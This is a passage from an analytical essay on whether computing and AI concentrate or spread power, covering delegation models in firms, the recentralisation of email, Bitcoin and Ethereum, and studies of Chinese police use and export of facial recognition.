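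The evidence has serious limits. The team visited once, so it had to reconstruct changes over time from interviews and records. The ratings were the investigators' own judgements, and an investigator who knew that a mayor was powerful may have been more inclined to believe that computers had helped him. The study covered only 42 cities, all of which already used computers. It also covered only power among officials. Police and planning departments might share influence more equally while both learned much more about residents, and the ratings would not show the second change.

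### Knowing and asking

Even if those in charge usually benefit, some technologies may give them reason to let other people decide. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) argue in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* that economists had missed this by treating all computing as one thing. Ambassadors once had to make major decisions alone because letters home took weeks, but better communications let ministers make those decisions themselves. Nurses, by contrast, can now treat many patients without a doctor because they can look up what they need to know.

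Their explanation uses a model by the economist Luis Garicano, one of the study's authors. Suppose a worker's problems lie on a scale from 0 to 1, from the most common to the rarest. The worker learns to handle everything up to a point *z* and asks a manager about the rest. Four quantities determine where *z* should be:

- *a* is the cost of teaching the worker the whole scale, so learning up to *z* costs *az*.
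- *h* is the manager's time that each question takes.
- *M* is the cost of a manager, including both wages and training.
- *f*(*z*) is how frequently problems at point *z* come up.

If *F*(*z*) is the share of problems that the worker can handle, the firm pays

*az* + *h*(1 − *F*(*z*))*M*

for each worker, on top of the worker's wage. Teaching the worker slightly more raises the first part at the rate *a* and cuts the second at the rate *h* · *f*(*z*) · *M*. The cheapest arrangement is therefore where the two rates are equal:

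*a* = *h* · *f*(*z*) · *M*.

As an invented example, let *f*(*z*) = 2(1 − *z*), so that problems become steadily rarer along the scale. If *M* = 1, *a* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.25, then 0.2 = 0.5(1 − *z*), so *z* = 0.6. The table shows what happens when technology halves one or both costs.

| Change | *z* | Problems passed to a manager | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 16% | 25 |
| Learning costs half as much | 0.8 | 4% | 100 |
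| Asking costs half as much | 0.2 | 64% | 12.5 |
| Both cost half as much | 0.6 | 16% | 50 |

Cheaper learning pushes decisions down to the worker, while cheaper asking pulls them up to the manager. If a computer makes both cheaper, the effects can cancel out, which may be why studies that simply counted computers found no clear pattern. (The number of workers per manager falls when asking gets cheaper in this example, but the general model allows it to rise.)

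Bloom and colleagues tested the model by combining a 2006 survey of plant managers with a commercial database of the technology that firms used. The main sample has 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked the managers how much they could invest without head office's permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales.

The study uses two technologies to represent easier access to information. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's records of orders, stock, staff and finance into one system, which helps plant managers. Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps workers solve production problems. The study uses intranets, the private data links between a company's sites, to represent easier communication.

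Plant managers in firms with ERP scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on autonomy, and those in firms with intranets scored 0.19 lower. The number of computers per employee made no significant difference. CAD/CAM raised the chance that workers mostly set their own pace and tasks by about 10 percentage points, from an average of under 8%, but only about 3% of the firms in that comparison had it, so the estimate depends on very few cases. Workers in firms with intranets also had less autonomy, though this could easily be due to chance.

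A firm that trusts its plant managers might be more likely to buy ERP. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier, SAP, is based, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz to study printing. Firms nearer Walldorf were more likely to use SAP's software, but no more likely to use its competitors'. For intranets, they used the price of data lines in each country, which should matter most in industries that rely heavily on those lines.

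Both methods gave effects in the predicted direction, but the effects were about ten times the simple estimate for ERP and fifteen times for intranets. The ERP test used only 161 firms, and Bloom and colleagues admit that distance and line prices predict adoption less strongly than they would like. Weak predictors can produce greatly inflated estimates, so the direction of the effects is much more credible than their size.

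The results are also hard to explain in other ways. If these technologies mattered mainly because they helped plants coordinate with each other, intranets should also have increased autonomy. If they mattered because they helped head office check on people, both should probably have reduced autonomy.

In this model, however, the firm lets workers make more decisions because that is cheaper, and it can take those decisions back when costs change. A plant manager who can hire staff without asking has more freedom at work, but head office can still dismiss her. Bloom and colleagues measure how far those at the top delegate decisions, not how far anyone can resist the people at the top.

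### Who chooses the machine

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the American historian David Noble described two ways of automating the machine tools that cut metal parts. Managers could choose one that relied on workers' knowledge or one that moved that knowledge to an office. With "record-playback", which General Electric and other firms developed in the 1940s, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements so that it could repeat them. With numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements mathematically and sent them to the workshop on tape.

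Numerical control won, with the US Air Force paying for much of its development and then buying more than 100 machines for its contractors. Noble argued that managers also liked it because it took control of production away from machinists, who could slow the work when they disagreed with management.

There was also a good technical reason to choose numerical control. It could cut complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to make by hand, while a recording could only repeat what a machinist had managed to do. This explains the Air Force's interest better than it explains why workshops with simpler jobs adopted the same system. One history can't show how much managers' wish for control mattered compared with the military's money and needs.

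Numerical control also left open who would be in charge. Programs contained mistakes, so factories still needed machinists who could see that a cut was going wrong. At a Norwegian arms factory in Kongsberg, which had a strong union, Noble found machinists editing the programs themselves. The machines were much the same as those in American factories where managers did not allow program editing on the shop floor.

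This helps explain how Kraemer and Dutton's findings and those of Bloom and colleagues can both be right. A tool's features affect which decisions are easy to make at each level, but the people in charge usually choose the tool and decide who may use which features. In Bloom and colleagues' simple estimates, a head office that installs both ERP and an intranet leaves its plant managers with about as much autonomy as before, since the effects are +0.19 for ERP and −0.19 for the intranet. A head office that wants more control can install only the intranet, though a union or city council with a say in the purchase might insist on something else.

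The two studies also measure different things. A mayor can use a computer to monitor departments, let them make more routine decisions, and become more powerful as a result. The studies would conflict if technologies that make information easier to get regularly weakened the bosses who chose them, but neither study shows that.

### Larger firms

A technology can also spread decisions within firms while concentrating production in fewer firms. Bloom and colleagues found that firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software were more likely to have several plants, as their model predicts. If plant managers can solve more problems themselves, one head office can oversee more plants.

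The largest American corporations were increasing their share of corporate assets long before computers. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) estimated from tax statistics that the top 1% of corporations held 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose fastest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

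Computers therefore cannot have started the trend, though they may have helped it spread to shops and services. In an earlier version of their paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) found that concentration rose along with an industry's investment in research and information technology, which they took as a sign of growing economies of scale. They found no significant relationship with the number of antitrust cases or the antitrust budget, and foreign trade alone did not fit the timing. But large firms may simply invest more in technology, and the published article omits this analysis of causes.

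These figures also don't show that a handful of companies run the economy. The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1% was about 58,000 firms. Kwon and colleagues also say that their data do not measure market power. If a national chain opens the second shop in a town, its share of national sales rises, but local customers have more choice. The chain may still gain power over its suppliers and staff, which neither its share of national sales nor the choice of local shops would measure.

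### When local knowledge can travel

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much of the knowledge an economy needs is local, and people often can't put it into words. For example, a café manager may know which customers will come in when it rains. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that advanced AI could weaken this obstacle to central planning. It can learn from sales records, recordings and workers' behaviour, and turn local knowledge into something that head office can copy. It can also process far more of that information than any human planner.

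Their model is about whether head office or local managers should own the cafés. A manager who owns her café works harder to learn local tastes, because she would keep some of the benefit even if she fell out with the company. Head office can make her efforts more valuable by coordinating them with those of other cafés. But if she alone has the local knowledge and cannot pass it on, head office gains nothing from owning the café, so she should own it.

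Once AI makes her knowledge transferable, the answer depends on four quantities. There are *N* managers, and head office can process information about *K* of their cafés. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and she could get a fraction α of that value alone, without coordination. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

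With ten cafés, α = 0.1 and a head office that can process only five of them, central ownership is guaranteed to win if coordination makes effort at least 2.24 times as valuable. If AI lets the head office process all ten, the threshold falls to 1.12. Central ownership can also win below these thresholds.

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from older technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and give out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central staff decided what each store would stock. These cases show that head offices can use computers to take over local decisions. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose them as illustrations, and both companies already had authority over their shops, so the cases fit reinforcement equally well. Like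 ERP, Walmart's network could also have given store managers better information for making their own decisions, but the company used it to make those decisions centrally.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. A machine on Mars has to act alone because signals take minutes to arrive, and AI trained on past cases may fail on rare ones. Laws can also require a human professional to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but they think centralisation may not rise steadily during the transition.

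The economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move from head offices to local managers. If AI makes what head offices know, such as how to run a supply chain or a marketing campaign, available to everyone, a franchisee might be able to leave the chain and run her own café. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He also points out that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, so these abilities need not stay at head office.

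Garicano's model allows for both outcomes. An AI tutor that helps a barista fix the coffee machine lowers *a*, so she needs to ask less. An AI expert at head office that answers every café's questions lowers *h* and *M*, so asking about everything becomes cheaper. In the earlier example, halving *M* reduces *z* from 0.6 to 0.2, as halving *h* does.

With AI, though, it can be hard to tell whether a worker knows the answer herself or is asking the centre for it. If the barista's tutor runs on the company's servers and follows instructions that head office can rewrite overnight, she may be carrying out head office's decisions even if she never calls a manager. A survey like Bloom and colleagues' might still record her as having more autonomy. Goldfarb's example of online marketplaces has a similar problem. Millions of small sellers on Amazon choose their own products and prices, but Amazon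 sets the rules they sell under.

Whether local or central knowledge travels more easily will therefore depend partly on contracts and who can enforce them, as well as on concentration among AI suppliers. A chain can require its cafés to share their sales data while keeping its own supplier prices secret. Café owners who negotiate together might win the right to keep their data, choose their own AI supplier and take their records with them if they leave. A single franchisee whose lease is about to expire is unlikely to win any of these rights.

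## Whether systems built to be decentralised stay that way

The makers of the internet, email and Bitcoin could build shared control into their designs. That put them in a better position than a café owner who bargains with a chain for some control over a system somebody else designed. If design can keep power spread out, it should still be spread out in these systems.

### The internet and email

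The internet has no central authority that can approve or refuse a new website. In *RFC 9518* (2023), Mark Nottingham, who has worked on web standards since the late 1990s, thinks open technical standards are necessary but not sufficient to keep such a system decentralised. The document gives his own view and is not an official standard.

Nottingham calls an internet function centralised if only one party or a small group can observe it, control it or extract rent from it. This differs from technical centralisation, where one broken cable or server stops everything, and from political centralisation, where one country controls a function for everyone. Engineers can fix technical centralisation by adding servers, but that does not address the other two kinds.

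Some functions need a centre. Two people cannot both own the same web address, so somebody has to keep a single list of names. Email needs much less centralisation, because anyone may run a mail server and open standards define how servers exchange messages.

Far fewer organisations now run their own email servers. Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs, found that among the million most popular domains, 44.6% of those that receive email ran their own server in 2016, against 22.4% in July 2026. Google now receives the mail for 21.8% of them and Microsoft for 16.8%. The two companies have smaller shares of the wider market. Across 30.3 million domains, DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* found that 12.0% used Google and 9.6% used Microsoft. Another 4.5% used a version of Microsoft's service that GoDaddy resells, so the two companies' systems handle email for about 26% of that sample. Both studies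 count domains rather than people or messages.

Spam explains much of the change. Mail servers have become harder to run as spam defences have grown more complicated, so organisations pay a specialist to run them. Large providers also set their own rules about what counts as spam. If Gmail rejects a small server's messages, that server's users can't reach a large share of the people they write to, while Gmail's users hardly notice.

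A business that owns its domain can move its email away from Google, keep its addresses and still write to everyone who uses Gmail, but a person with a gmail.com address has to give it up when leaving. Chat services offer much less freedom. They have had an open standard, XMPP, for more than twenty years, but companies don't have to follow it. Nottingham notes that many of the largest services using XMPP never connected to the others. Google's chat service did connect, until Google began replacing it in 2013.

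Design has also had a lasting success. On the early web, network operators could place machines between a reader and a website to read or alter the pages. Encryption now prevents this, though operators can still block a site. Websites can still see everything their visitors do on them, so encryption did nothing to limit Google or Facebook.

### Personal computers

The Californian hobbyists whom Barak admires got the cheap machines they wanted. The Altair, a kit computer, went on sale in 1975, and two years later several companies were selling ready-made computers. IBM joined them in 1981 with a machine made mostly from other companies' parts. Competitors soon wrote their own version of the one essential piece of code that IBM owned, and IBM lost control of the design.

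Microsoft gained what IBM lost, because nearly all the copies of IBM's PC needed Microsoft's operating system. The system's many users attracted programmers, whose programs attracted more users. By the late 1990s Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, and in 2001 an American appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had protected this monopoly illegally. Even then, PC owners could install programs without Microsoft's permission, which is how Linux and the first web browsers spread.

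From the mid-2000s, much computing moved back into large data centres. A company that rents computers by the hour doesn't have to repair them or guess how many it will need next year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now supply well over half of the market for rented computing. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) summarises research that found a similar shift in web hosting, where market forces pushed independent operators onto a few shared providers. People still own their computers, but they keep files in accounts that a provider can close.

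### Bitcoin

Bitcoin replaces a bank's records with a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. About every ten minutes one "miner" wins the right to add a block of transactions, and each miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. If one party had more than half of all the miners' computing power, it could rewrite recent records and shut others out. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) shows mathematically that decentralised agreement on the ledger could not last once one party held that much.

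This lottery gives small miners a reason to join together. The network adds about 144 blocks a day, so a miner with one hundred-thousandth of the network's computing power would win about once every 694 days. In a pool, she earns roughly the same on average but receives a small payment every day. Pools therefore work as insurance against irregular income, which is how *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2022) explains their dominance. Bitcoin's design made this insurance attractive, though nobody intended it to.

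Pool operators usually choose which transactions go into a block. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) reports that the two largest pools had less than 30% of mining power in May 2017 and more than 55% in December 2023. Several smaller pools also seem to pass on work from AntPool, one of the two largest, under their own names. If they do, six operators were producing more than 95% of blocks by 2025. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, in a snapshot from about October 2026, gives Foundry 26.6%, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, or 64% together.

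Members can switch to another pool if an operator misbehaves, which limits what operators can do. But mining capacity is concentrated among the members too. Makarov and Schoar traced payments from the pools and found that about 50 miners controlled close to half of it. Concentration rose when the price of bitcoin fell, so an attack would be easiest when the network was already in trouble.

Other designs have also become more centralised. Monero, another cryptocurrency, uses a puzzle that suits ordinary processors, so people can mine without special equipment. *Lattice* (2026), a proposal for a new currency, reports that Monero's mining still moved towards pools, cloud services and dedicated servers. A more direct remedy is to let pool members choose the transactions themselves. OCEAN, a pool that does this, had less than 1% of Bitcoin's mining power in April 2025 and 2.9% in the 2026 snapshot.

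Bitcoin's design has faced its hardest test so far in China. Makarov and Schoar estimate that 60–80% of mining took place there between 2015 and April 2020. In 2021 the government cracked down, and Fortune (2026) describes how Foundry, an American company, used the opportunity to become the largest pool operator. An autocratic government drove the miners out but could not shut down Bitcoin, which kept running throughout. It is less clear what would have happened if the government had seized the machines and used them, since most of the network's computing power was within its reach.

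Ownership is also concentrated. At the end of 2020, individual investors held 8.5 million bitcoins, and the top 1,000 of them held about 3 million. Exchanges and other intermediaries held another 5.5 million for their customers. Owning bitcoins doesn't give anyone a vote on the ledger, but an exchange can freeze a customer's coins if a court or a ministry tells it to. People accept this because if they kept their own coins and lost the password, they would lose the money. Investment funds have added another layer of intermediaries. *Bitcoin ETF Coinbase Custody Tops 80% of Assets* (MEXC, 2026) reports that Coinbase is the main custodian for over 80% of the assets in American exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin or ether, Ethereum's currency.

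### Ethereum

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Its users now "stake" ether, which means locking it up as a deposit, and the network picks who adds each block in proportion to the deposits. The minimum deposit is 32 ether, which *Your Loss is My Gain* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2026) values at over $100,000, so services that combine smaller deposits became popular.

Fortune (2022) reported that Lido, the largest staking service, had 32% of all staked ether in June 2022. This caused alarm because a party with more than a third can stop the network from making transactions final. Lido never passed that threshold, and Four Pillars puts its share at 20.7% in June 2026. The amount staked through Lido had more than doubled by then, but other services had grown faster.

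In Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), Lido's Will Shannon says that three exchanges, Coinbase, Kraken and Binance, are a greater danger than Lido because they hold around 30% of staked ether. He has an interest in saying so, and their share is only 17.8% in Yang and colleagues' table for February 2026. But he is right that a provider's share alone can mislead. An exchange mostly runs its own machines, whereas Lido spreads its deposits among about 700 operators, although 34 of them handle around 88% of the total.

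Ethereum's developers also tried to stop large stakers from gaining an advantage over small ones before the problem grew. Whoever orders the transactions in a block can profit from the order, for example by buying just before a large purchase raises the price. Large stakers would probably have been better at this. The developers therefore separated the job of ordering transactions from the job of proposing the block. Specialist "builders" now assemble most blocks and bid against each other, and the staker whose turn it is accepts the highest bid.

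This helped small stakers, but concentration appeared among the builders instead. In *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that no builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, while two had 87.7% by September 2024. Traders send their most profitable orders privately to the builders most likely to win, and a builder needs those orders to win. Between 2023 and 2025, 75 such exclusive streams of orders supplied 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. One of the two leaders has since moved its business into BuilderNet, a shared system that has about a quarter of the market, according to *Boost+* (2026). Zhang and colleagues still consider the concentration entrenched, and they attribute it to the separation, which created a market that favours large builders and is hard to enter.

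### Votes for sale

Many blockchain projects call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Their members vote on spending and rules, usually with one vote for each token they hold, and software carries out the result. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 342 DAOs in which voters with more than 5% of a proposal's votes controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary companies.

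Low turnout makes control cheap to buy. If the holders of a tenth of the tokens usually vote, a newcomer who buys slightly more than a tenth can outvote them all. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to win a vote. The software then worked as designed and sent part of Compound's reserves to a vault Humpy controlled.

Exchanges can also vote with their customers' deposits. In 2020 the businessman Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media, and the blockchain's elected operators froze his tokens. Several exchanges then used their customers' tokens to vote the operators out. Many users responded by copying the ledger to a new network, Hive, without Sun's tokens. Nobody can copy a bank this way, because its ledger is private and its customers' money would stay with the bank.

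### Social networks

Mastodon, which began in 2016, is a social network made up of thousands of servers, each with its own owner and rules. Users on different servers can follow each other. The social network Gab adopted the software in 2019. Many servers isolated Gab by refusing to connect to it because of the extremism it hosted, but they could not shut it down.

Choosing a server confused many newcomers to Mastodon, so in 2023 its developers began steering people who signed up through the official app towards mastodon.social, the largest server, which the developers run. This made joining easier and gave that server an advantage. Users who dislike the server can move to another and take their followers with them, but their old posts stay behind.

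Bluesky divides the work differently. One service stores a user's posts, another collects everyone's posts into a single stream, and an app displays them. Anyone may run any of these, but collecting every post costs far more than storing one person's, and the Bluesky company has run most of these services for most users. In April 2025 it hid dozens of accounts from people in Turkey at the government's request. Some independent apps still showed them, because the company had applied the restriction in its own app. The open design let readers in Turkey get around the restriction if they knew about the other apps, but a government could put pressure on those apps' developers too.

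### Why control gathers again

Economies of scale and network effects both favour large providers, but they have different remedies. A law that makes services connect to each other can weaken a network effect, because users no longer have to join the largest service to reach their friends, but it does little about large providers' lower costs. Email providers already connect to each other, yet email has become more concentrated because large providers can fight spam more cheaply. Security costs also tend to rise as a network becomes more popular, because it attracts more thieves and spammers.

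Email and Bitcoin both allow control to be spread out, as Buterin asks, but most people would rather let someone else run the software because it is more convenient. A dentist who moves her practice's email to Microsoft saves time and gives up very little, but if a million dentists do the same, Microsoft gains a good deal of power that none of them meant to give it.

Designers can also protect only the layers they have thought of. The hobbyists opened up the computer, but control became concentrated in the operating system and later in the data centre. Ethereum's developers protected stakers, but control became concentrated among block builders. Like Schneider, Nottingham finds in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?* that centralisation "has a habit of popping up elsewhere". The total can still fall, because a block builder with half the market has less power than a bank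 that keeps the only ledger.

Seth Frey, a researcher who studies institutions, argues in Enfascination's *Why decentralization is always ripe for co-optation* that a tool available to everyone is also available to those who are already dominant. Centralisation makes a dominant system more efficient, and decentralisation extends its reach. Video sites, for example, gave unknown performers an audience but also made the biggest stars bigger. Frey therefore asks whom a technology will help faster, and thinks that for most of these technologies it is the people already on top.

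Frey's evidence comes from American basketball. Leagues have changed their rules for more than a century to keep teams evenly matched, but results have become more predictable. If team A beats team B and B beats C, A is now more likely to beat C than it used to be. He concludes that advantages build up even when an authority works against them, so a decentralised system needs regular redistribution, much like a tax. Basketball is very different from computing, though, and the trend could have other causes. If teams now take more shots per game, luck matters less and the better team wins more often, even if the gap in skill has not changed.

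Frey also says that newcomers can't outgrow those who have already grown, but that claim is too strong. Foundry mined its first blocks at the end of 2020 and was the largest Bitcoin pool about a year later. Still, a newcomer usually needs time. Suppose an established firm has 100 units of business and grows by 10% a year, while a newcomer has 1 unit and grows by 50%. The newcomer overtakes it in year 15. In year 5 the newcomer has fewer than 8 units against 161, so the larger firm could easily buy it. Frey says he will take notice when someone has a plan to grow faster than the incumbents can co-opt them, which in this example means staying independent for 15 years.

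### Compared with what?

Most of these figures compare a system with its own past. To find out whether decentralising design worked, we would have to compare each system, at the same date, with the closed one people would otherwise have used.

*On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) measures centralisation with a score in which a provider's contribution grows with the square of its market share. A simple version adds up the squared shares, so a network with one owner scores 1. For popular email domains, Google and Microsoft contribute

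0.218² + 0.168² ≈ 0.076,

and everyone else adds very little, for a total of about 0.08. That is higher than it was when almost half of these domains ran their own servers. But if people had adopted one company's private messaging network instead of email, the score would have been 1. Email can have become more centralised since 2016 and still be far less centralised than that.

Such a score leaves out some important facts. Google and Microsoft are both American, so one government can give orders to both. The score also doesn't show whether a few participants together pass a critical threshold. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* calculates a similar index for mining pools, about 0.15 on this scale, and labels the market "unconcentrated", yet three pools together have the majority needed for an attack. A full comparison would also record how hard it is for users to leave and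 what the party in control can do to those who stay.

Ideally, researchers would find similar places that adopted open or closed systems for reasons unrelated to who held power there, and follow them for decades. The nearest comparison so far, *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026), is much weaker. It compares Ethereum with the blockchain associated with the exchange Binance, and finds that Binance's is more centralised and resists censorship less well. Two builders produce more than 87% of the blocks on Binance's blockchain, but Ethereum's two largest builders had reached the same level in 2024, and the two networks differ in many ways besides their openness.

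Some historical evidence favours open systems. In the 1980s France had Minitel, a successful national network on which service providers needed the telephone authority's approval. Tim Berners-Lee needed no one's approval to put the web on the internet in 1991. Google also needed no approval when it later entered the email market, where Yahoo and Microsoft were well ahead. The open entry that let Google become powerful also allows new competitors to challenge it.

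### Law and shared governance

Where a central point is unavoidable, an institution can limit what its operator does. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) oversees the list of internet names, and governments, companies and users have a say in its decisions. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russia's domains. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. Nottingham considers such bodies useful for narrow functions but warns that the interests they govern can capture them. They also take a lot of work to set up and keep legitimate.

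Public policy has also kept ownership spread out. Schneider, in *Web3 Is the Opportunity We Have Had All Along*, points to American credit unions, farm co-operatives and rural electricity co-operatives, which grew because the government helped them get finance. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, since private companies saw little profit in long lines with few customers. Federal loans let farmers build their own networks with the same kind of poles and wires the private companies used, and many of these co-operatives still belong to their customers. Schneider thinks blockchains make shared ownership easier to try but don't guarantee it.

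Law can also make it easier to leave a provider. Nottingham wants standards to make switching easy for users, and because standards are voluntary, he sees legal mandates as a way to get them adopted. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with users of two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal, a more private messenger, had already said that it would not connect, because it did not trust the larger services to protect its users' data. The Act as passed did not apply this duty to social networks, so Facebook did not have to connect to Mastodon.

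## What AI has done so far for autocratic governments

The makers of email and Bitcoin wanted to spread control, whereas many of the customers for facial recognition in China are police forces that want more of it. Economists have measured this use of AI more carefully than any other in an autocracy.

### What the Chinese police bought

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined three sets of records. The first covered 9,267 cases of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as boycott threats. The second covered almost 3 million government contracts from a finance ministry database, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies had awarded to facial recognition companies. The third was a government register of software, which listed what those companies had produced.

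When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

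It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where unrest is common, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. When unrest broke out somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain in other prefectures helped predict whether it would break out there too. They used a statistical procedure to pick the most useful combinations from 18 weather measures. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

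It did. In their main estimate, one standard deviation more protest weather raised unrest by

0.92 − 0.23*A*

standard deviations, where *A* is how far the police's past purchases were above average, also in standard deviations. For an average force the effect is 0.92, and for a force with *A* = 1 it is 0.69, or a quarter less. Where police had bought both the software and the cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

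Although the weather is random, the purchases were not, and a force that bought a lot of software may also have been better run or had more informers. Beraja and colleagues checked whether AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had the same effect, and found that they did not. Past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion didn't explain the result either. These checks rule out several explanations but not all. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is significant only at the 10% level.

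The unrest figures also come from news reports in a country that censors news. If police with better technology also kept more incidents out of the news, recorded unrest would fall further than real unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats show a similar pattern even though they differ in sensitivity. The study is good evidence that facial recognition helped local police contain unrest, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

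The companies gained as well. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Companies whose first contracts in such places came from other public bodies gained less. The police contracts also tripled the chance that a company would start exporting. There was no sign that other AI companies lost out.

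The likely reason is that police contracts give companies a lot of data, and a company can use what it learns from police footage to build software for shops. In 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a system covering at least 30 million people, and few private customers could offer data on that scale. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality, but the exports suggest at least some were competitive.

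Economists have often expected autocracy to hold back innovation, because a ruler can seize any business that succeeds. But the Chinese government, worried about unrest, paid for better software, which then made unrest easier to contain. This complicates the integration argument, which tends to treat a technology as finished before anyone decides how to use it. The Chinese police were integrating facial recognition into their work while companies were still developing it, and they influenced what those companies built.

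### Who buys it abroad

Those results describe the facial recognition of the 2010s. A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), identified 1,636 deals to export the technology between 2008 and 2021, mostly from companies' own announcements. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

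| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as weak democracies and autocracies did, but they are richer and buy more of most advanced technology. After allowing for this, Beraja and colleagues find that weak democracies and autocracies bought slightly more surveillance AI than their other purchases would suggest. Compared with its exports of other advanced products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not show this pattern.

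The timing of the deals suggests that the buyers wanted help dealing with unrest. In weak democracies and autocracies, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest made a deal with China 7 to 10 percentage points more likely in the same year, with no rise in the years before or after. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern as the deals, but purchases of other advanced technology from China did not.

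Elections also became less fair in the weak democracies and autocracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Of the 21 countries that bought the most in such periods, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. These figures are weak evidence, because one more democratisation among the heavy buyers would have doubled their rate. Beraja and colleagues do not say that the technology caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to increase his control may buy cameras and rig elections as part of the same plan.

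Two other comparisons suggest that the buyer matters more than the seller. Elections also got worse in weak democracies and autocracies that bought American systems during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. They did not get worse in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. The integration argument predicts both results. But the index covers elections, including whether the opposition can run and whether the media are biased, so it would miss police using cameras to frighten people away from protests while leaving the vote count alone.

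The data also cover only what governments and companies bought, not how they used it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Nobody has counted how many buyers do this.

Carrozza and colleagues expect ready-made systems to matter most in partly democratic countries, though they haven't measured this. They name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested governments. Beraja and colleagues put weak democracies and autocracies in one group, so their results can't show which of the two gains more.

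There is also some tension in PRIO's account, because if control in China still depends on neighbourhood officials, a country that buys only the cameras should get less from them than China does. But a president who wants to weaken his opponents before an election doesn't need to control every street. A few hundred police officers with a good search tool may be enough to follow the opposition's organisers.

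### Protest in a watched country

In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) sees the ability to suppress any protest as the main danger of AI in authoritarian regimes. No government has that ability yet. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns, and some criticised the national leadership directly. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December, and the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters.

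Carrozza and colleagues go further, citing the China Dissent Monitor, a database that the American organisation Freedom House started in 2022. It has recorded more and more protests, even as digital surveillance has grown. Many are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and censorship does not resolve these problems. The PRIO researchers accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent, but they think the technology has clearly achieved less than was promised.

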